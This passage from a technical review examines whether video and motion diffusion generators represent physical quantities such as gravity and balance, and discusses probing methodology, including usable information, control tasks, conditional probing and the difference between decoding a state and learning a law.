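With $s$ above 1, the videos match the prompt better but no longer follow the probabilities that the network learned, so a slight preference for one outcome can become a strong one. Sadeghi and colleagues could vary $s$ in only one generator, where lowering it spread the outcomes more evenly but left fewer readable videos. Pu and colleagues instead chose starting noise that was more varied than independent draws. This cut the average distance from 0.30 to 0.20 for LTX-2.3, most of whose scenes were unreadable, and by only about 0.01 for Wan 2.2 and Cosmos 3. Li, Wang and colleagues improved the physics of single videos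 by adjusting attention during the early sampling steps that fix an object's path. None of these changes came close to removing the errors.

The prompt is another possible cause. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when an apple falls in a generated video, it is unclear whether the scene's dynamics or the words of the prompt made it fall. Many probing studies use an empty prompt, while most output tests use a written one, so the two may not test the network in the same state. But prompts don't control events very reliably. When Pu and colleagues named the outcome they wanted, four generators produced it only 38 to 58 per cent of the time. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Video*, found that generators with sound expressed the correct causal reasoning more reliably in words than in the picture. These generators may have the right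 answer available as language but fail to use it in the video.

Unrealistic training footage probably explains some of the slow falls. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest that slow-motion clips bias generators towards low speeds, and that compressing video in time smooths out acceleration. A mixture of playback speeds could also explain why effective gravity varies so much from one video to the next. Playback speed can't easily explain the results with two balls, because slow motion slows both equally. Cartoons and special effects could teach a generator that objects in one scene may fall differently, but they would need a very strong influence to affect plain drops of sports balls.

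That leaves the possibility that generators represent states without the laws that connect them. A network could encode a ball's height, speed and even acceleration in a given video, and have learned that a ball in the air is usually lower in the next frame, without having a rule that gives every falling object the same acceleration. This would explain the uneven pairs of balls, the leaning pencil and the imitation of training examples in the small models of Kang and colleagues. *World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that generators capture regularities in how things move but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. That is a rather strict standard, since a network could follow a law closely without enforcing it exactly, but current generators often don't follow the law closely either.

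I find this the most convincing explanation for the two-ball errors, although sampling and training footage probably contribute to the other errors. Researchers could test it by recording a generator's activations while it makes a video of two falling balls. If probes decode the same gravity for both balls but the balls fall at different rates, the error arises between the internal representation and the finished video. If the probes decode two different values, the network did not represent a common gravity for both balls.

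## What a successful probe establishes

Whether that experiment would settle anything depends on what a good probe score means. The score could reflect information already in the network's input, or a calculation the probe performed itself. Most tools for telling these apart come from research on language models.

### Information that a readout can use

Suppose a network computes its activations $h$ from an input $x$. The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, states that for any property $y$ of the input,

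$$I(y; h) \le I(y; x)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another for someone with unlimited computing power. Adding random noise to the input doesn't change this limit, as long as the noise is unrelated to $y$. So no layer of a video generator can carry more information about the gravity in a clip than the clip's clean latent and the prompt do together.

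The information usable by a simple readout can grow. Suppose a ball starts a clip on the left or the right and ends it on the left or the right, with all four combinations equally likely. The property $y$ is whether the ball changed sides.

| Start, $x_1$ | End, $x_2$ | Changed sides, $y$ | Product, $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (left) | −1 (left) | 0 | 1 |
| −1 (left) | 1 (right) | 1 | −1 |
| 1 (right) | −1 (left) | 1 | −1 |
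| 1 (right) | 1 (right) | 0 | 1 |

The two positions determine $y$, so they carry one bit of information about it. But a linear probe on them has an R² of 0, because neither position is correlated with $y$ and so no weighted sum of them is. If a network multiplies the positions, the linear probe $(1 - x_1x_2)/2$ is right every time. The product carries the same one bit about $y$ as the positions did, but the ball's position can no longer be recovered from it.

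Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a measurement. Choose a family $V$ of readouts, such as all linear probes, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible values of $y$. The uncertainty left after seeing $x$ is the lowest average log loss that any readout in the family achieves, and usable information is the reduction in that loss:

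$$H_V(y \mid x) = \min_{f \in V}\ \text{average of } \left[-\log f(y \mid x)\right], \qquad I_V(x \to y) = H_V(y) - H_V(y \mid x)$$

$H_V(y)$ is the loss without any input. Processing the input can increase usable information unless $V$ contains every possible function, in which case usable information equals mutual information. For example, Xu and colleagues note that an encrypted message carries as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. They describe such an increase as violating the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that it is not a violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is only about words, since mutual information obeys the inequality either way.

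For readouts that predict a number with normally distributed errors, usable information is $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{1-R^2}$ nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Kneifl and colleagues' linear probes for gravity in Wan had an R² of 0.92 on the activations and 0.27 on the input, or roughly 1.26 and 0.16 nats. That is a large gain in usable information, although the mutual information cannot have grown. Esmati and colleagues write that the diffusion model "constructs" the plausibility signal, which can therefore only mean that it makes the signal usable. The later test of Wan's latent did find the signal there.

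The distinction matters even more during generation. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt determine the finished video, so they contain full information about where a ball will land before the network has computed anything.

### What the probe learns by itself

A powerful probe can score highly even when the network contributes little. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all sentences. A probe can do well on this only by recognising words and memorising their tags.

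They call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*. A linear probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units did about as well on the real task (97.3 per cent) but reached 92.8 per cent on the control, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular method for constraining probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

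A control task is a stricter baseline than shuffled labels. If every image has its own random label, nothing the probe memorises helps it on new images. In a control task the labels are arbitrary but consistent, so memorising them also improves the test score. For depth, a researcher could give each kind of object a random "distance" that stays the same in every image. A probe that learned these distances easily might also get real depth partly right by identifying sofas and assigning them their usual distance.

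The control has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, gave each position in a chain of reasoning a random label, shared by all states at that position, because a state's position partly predicted its real label. The equivalent for generated videos would be to give each generator a random label, shared by all its clips.

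*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the ideal solver of a control task is a pure memoriser. A probe with a low control score memorises badly but might still compute a lot. This is a serious limitation of control tasks for the larger video probes, which could work out distances without memorising any scenes. Huang and colleagues' frame-by-frame DINOv2 control is better suited to that problem.

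### What a layer adds to a baseline

Many studies probe the activations and a baseline separately, then subtract the baseline's score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this can hide what the activations contribute. Suppose a quantity is the sum of two unrelated parts that account for 80 and 20 per cent of its variation. A linear probe can recover only the larger part from the input and only the smaller part from a layer. The separate probes then have an R² of 0.8 for the input and 0.2 for the layer, and the difference of −0.6 suggests that the layer is useless. A linear probe given both has an R² of 1, so the layer adds 0.2 to what a linear probe can recover from the input alone.

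*Conditional probing* measures this second number. It compares a probe on the baseline $B$ with a probe on the baseline and the activations together:

$$\text{score}(B, h) - \text{score}(B)$$

The first of ELMo's two main layers had 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech when measured by subtraction, and the second had 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers was in information that the input layer already provided.

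The same method might change some results for video. In Open-Sora, probes predicted total momentum with an R² of 0.58 from the activations and 0.59 from the input, so the network seems to contribute nothing. But if the two probes make different errors, a probe given both the activations and the input would do better than either.

### Testing whether a generator "knows more than it shows"

The subtitle of the paper by Esmati and colleagues, "When Video Diffusion Models Know More Than They Show", is in one sense true of every diffusion model. The network computes its clean-sample estimate from the activations and the noisy input (and in some models the prompt), so the estimate can't contain any information about the finished sample that isn't already in them. The narrower claim is that a readout of the activations can extract information about the finished sample that an equally good readout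 of the estimate could not.

Ghorbani ran the strictest test of this so far, on models that turn a sentence into six seconds of human movement. They were two versions of MDM, with 50 and 1,000 denoising steps, and a third model called MotionDiffuse. These models generate the positions of a body's joints instead of pixels, so a program can calculate the physics of any movement by formula, with no tracking software and no second network to supply labels. For a jump, the program fits a parabola to the height of the body's centre of mass:

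$$c(t) = a_0 + a_1 t + a_2 t^2$$

The downward acceleration is $-2a_2$, which should be 9.81 metres per second squared. The program can do the same for the estimate at every step. Some thresholds, such as how low a foot must be to count as touching the floor, are judgement calls. But on 1,801 recordings of real people, the program classed only 0.09 per cent of frames as floating.

Each model generated 3,000 movements from 250 mixed prompts and 2,940 from prompts about jumping. Ghorbani recorded the layer activations and the model's estimate of the movement during generation, then used them to predict the physics of the finished movement. One target was balance, defined as how far the centre of mass, adjusted for its speed, lies inside the area of support formed by the feet.

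A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on a layer of MotionDiffuse predicted the final balance with an R² of 0.62, while the balance calculated from the estimate had an R² of only 0.12. This is the usual comparison, and it suggested that the layer held information missing from the estimate. But the probe had been trained on thousands of examples, while the calculated value had received only a simple linear correction. Ghorbani therefore trained readouts of both the estimate and the layer, using a linear model or a small neural network for each, whichever did better on validation prompts. Another readout received both inputs and could ignore the layer if that worked better. The table gives R², except for flight, where it gives AUC.

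| Quantity and model | Calculated from the estimate | Linear probe on a layer | Tuned readout of the estimate | Tuned readout of the layer | Tuned readout of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, MDM (50 steps) | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| Balance, MotionDiffuse | 0.124 | 0.620 | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 |
| In flight or not, MDM (50 steps) | 0.876 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
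| Fall rate, MDM (50 steps) | 0.152 | 0.374 | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| Fall rate, MDM (1,000 steps) | 0.161 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.363 |
| Fall rate, MotionDiffuse | 0.289 | 0.326 | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 |

For balance and flight, the advantage of the layers disappeared. Adding a layer to the estimate gained at most 0.01 in any of the three models.

A gain of zero could also mean that the method can't detect small gains. As a positive control, Ghorbani took the errors left by the readout of the estimate, mixed them with noise and added the result to the layer's activations in a random direction. The amount of noise set how much a linear readout could gain from this hidden signal. In the balance test, the method detected even the weakest signal, worth 0.005 in R². In the flight test, the overall AUC hardly changed because it was already so close to its maximum. A stricter score, which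 compares movements only at the same moment of the same prompt, did reveal the signal. The real layers added nothing on that score either.

The fall rate of jumps was the exception. In the 50-step MDM, adding a layer raised R² from 0.351 to 0.428. In usable information, the gain is

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-0.351}{1-0.428} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.649}{0.572} \approx 0.063 \text{ nats}$$

This modest gain reduces the typical prediction error by about 6 per cent, from roughly 1.8 to 1.7 metres per second squared. The gain was not just due to the layer encoding when the jump happens, because it remained at 0.069 in frames where the estimate already showed the body in the air. Adding the prompt to the readout didn't explain it either.

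The gain shrank to 0.043 at 40 per cent of denoising and to less than 0.02 at 60 per cent. It has to vanish by the end, when the estimate becomes the finished movement. In MotionDiffuse it was only 0.025 to begin with, and it disappeared in one of two repeat fits. So early in denoising, MDM's layers contain a little information about a jump that its estimate doesn't yet show.

These results still depend on the readouts. A more powerful readout might find information about balance in the layers that the tuned networks missed, and the data-processing inequality doesn't rule that out.

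### How far this carries over to video

Nobody has run the same test on a video generator. Most video probes use existing clips, so they measure how well the network extracts a property of its input. To repeat the test, a researcher would have to record the activations while the model generates, say, a falling ball, track the ball in the finished video, then compare a probe on the activations with an equally tuned readout of the clean-sample estimate. A fair comparison would be harder because early estimates of a video are blurry, and reading a fall from them may take a large network and thousands of examples.

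Two studies of other generators come close. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* trained probes on early activations to predict automatic quality scores for the finished picture. According to Ghorbani, the probes beat a ready-made evaluator applied to the decoded estimate, but such an evaluator isn't tuned to unfinished pictures. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that generate several possible paths for a car. In three of four settings, a linear probe on the first step's activations picked better paths than a selector given the true quality of each path's early preview. Even that selector isn't the fairest comparison, because a preview's quality can differ from the finished path's, and a readout trained on the previews might have learned to correct for the difference.

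The body-movement results therefore cast doubt on the stronger readings of "know more than they show", but they don't refute those readings for video. The one exception was a rate of fall, which is similar to the gravity that Kneifl and colleagues decoded, so gravity would be a good quantity to test first.

Ghorbani recommends five checks for studies that claim to find hidden knowledge in a generator:

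1. Tune the readout of the clean-sample estimate as thoroughly as the probe on the activations, and choose both from the same kinds of model. Report how much each layer adds to the estimate, and run a positive control.
2. Score within groups that share a prompt or a scene, and show how the result changes with the amount of training data. With 25 training prompts, the balance calculated directly from MDM's estimate beat every trained readout. With 50, the tuned readout of the estimate was ahead.
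3. Before calling a property absent from the input, try simple fixed transformations of the input as well as linear probes.
4. Find out what makes the target vary. In the mixed set of prompts, most of the airborne frames came from bodies that floated, so a probe for "gravity" mainly had to tell floating from falling.
5. When using a probe to abandon bad samples early, compare it with scoring the decoded estimate, and report what a perfect detector would save. For MDM, stopping when the estimate showed a floating body saved 3 to 10 per cent of the computation, and a perfect detector would have saved only 7 to 23 per cent.

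### State and law

A probe that reads a ball's height and velocity shows that the network represents part of the scene's *state*, but not that it applies a *law*, the rule that leads from one state to the next.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits accurately has also learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next, and its R² on new systems was above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar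 systems. None resembled Newton's law, and three didn't include the distance. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

The task may explain part of the failure. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the transformer had little evidence about that factor in the force. This doesn't explain why the distance was missing, since the distance follows directly from the positions.

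Vafa and colleagues note that when several descriptions of the state are decodable, an ordinary probe can't show which one the model uses. They therefore train the model further on many small, artificial tasks that depend only on the state, and examine how it generalises. In one test, they took a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained it to output the board after a series of moves. Its boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct ones. The model had apparently kept only as much of the state as it needed to predict moves.

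In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the orbit model's input format, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins. The model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. A linear probe could recover a bin's position with an R² of only 0.86, too inaccurate for calculating distances reliably. Liu and colleagues trained new models on continuous coordinates, added noise to the past positions, and varied how many past positions each model could use.

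| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model that sees 100 past positions fits an ellipse to them and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done, while the model that sees only two calculates a force, like Newton. Yet a probe could still decode the force, at about 0.9, from the first model, which apparently doesn't use it. In these simulations the force depends only on the planet's position, so a probe can partly decode it from any network that represents position well. The evidence that the second model calculates with forces also comes from probes, and Liu and colleagues did not change the activations to check. But that conclusion has some independent support, because predicting the next position accurately from the last two requires working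 out something close to the acceleration.

The curve-fitting model also made the more accurate long-range predictions, because it could average out the noise in many past positions. Better predictions are therefore not evidence that a model has come closer to learning the law.

A video generator is more like the curve fitter because it processes all the frames of a clip together. Kneifl and colleagues' R² of 0.92 for gravity is what one would expect from a network that fits a smooth curve through the ball's positions and measures how sharply the curve bends, so it doesn't show that the network applies a law of gravity.

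### When a probe fails

A failed probe shows only that a certain kind of readout, with a certain amount of training data, did not find the property. For example, Alpamayo, one of the driving planners, uses a deterministic sampler, so the scene and the starting noise together determine the path. With one camera, a path chosen at random from 16 was off by 3.76 metres on average. When Zhang and colleagues chose the path with a linear readout of the starting noise, the error was 3.79 metres. A neural network reading the same noise reduced it to 3.26 metres, which suggests that the noise contained useful information the linear readout missed. A linear readout of the first step's activations reduced it further, to 3.09 metres.

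Too little data can have the same effect. Only 57 prompts in Ghorbani's mixed set led the 50-step MDM to produce bodies that fell, and the tuned readout of the estimate predicted their fall rate worse than a constant guess would. With the jump prompts, the same kind of readout on the same model had an R² of 0.35.

A probe can also fail because researchers describe the property differently from how the model encodes it. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work on Othello in which probing results depended on how the researchers described the board. Labelling the pieces by colour gave a different result from labelling them by whether they belonged to the player about to move, although the two descriptions are equivalent once you know whose turn it is. Similarly, a probe for speed in metres per second could fail on a generator that encodes speed in pixels per frame.

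Success with a simple probe is strong evidence that a property is easy to read. Failure with a powerful probe is better evidence that the property is missing than failure with a simple one, because a larger family of probes can, in principle, only extract more information. In practice, a powerful probe can also fail because it overfits. Given Alpamayo's activations, a neural network probe with 18.9 million parameters chose slightly worse paths than a linear probe with 73,728 weights.

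A positive control makes a probe's failure more informative because it shows how strong a signal must be for the probe to detect it. For example, before concluding that a video generator does not represent friction, a researcher could add a weak signal encoding the true friction to its activations and check that the same probe, with the same number of videos, detects it.
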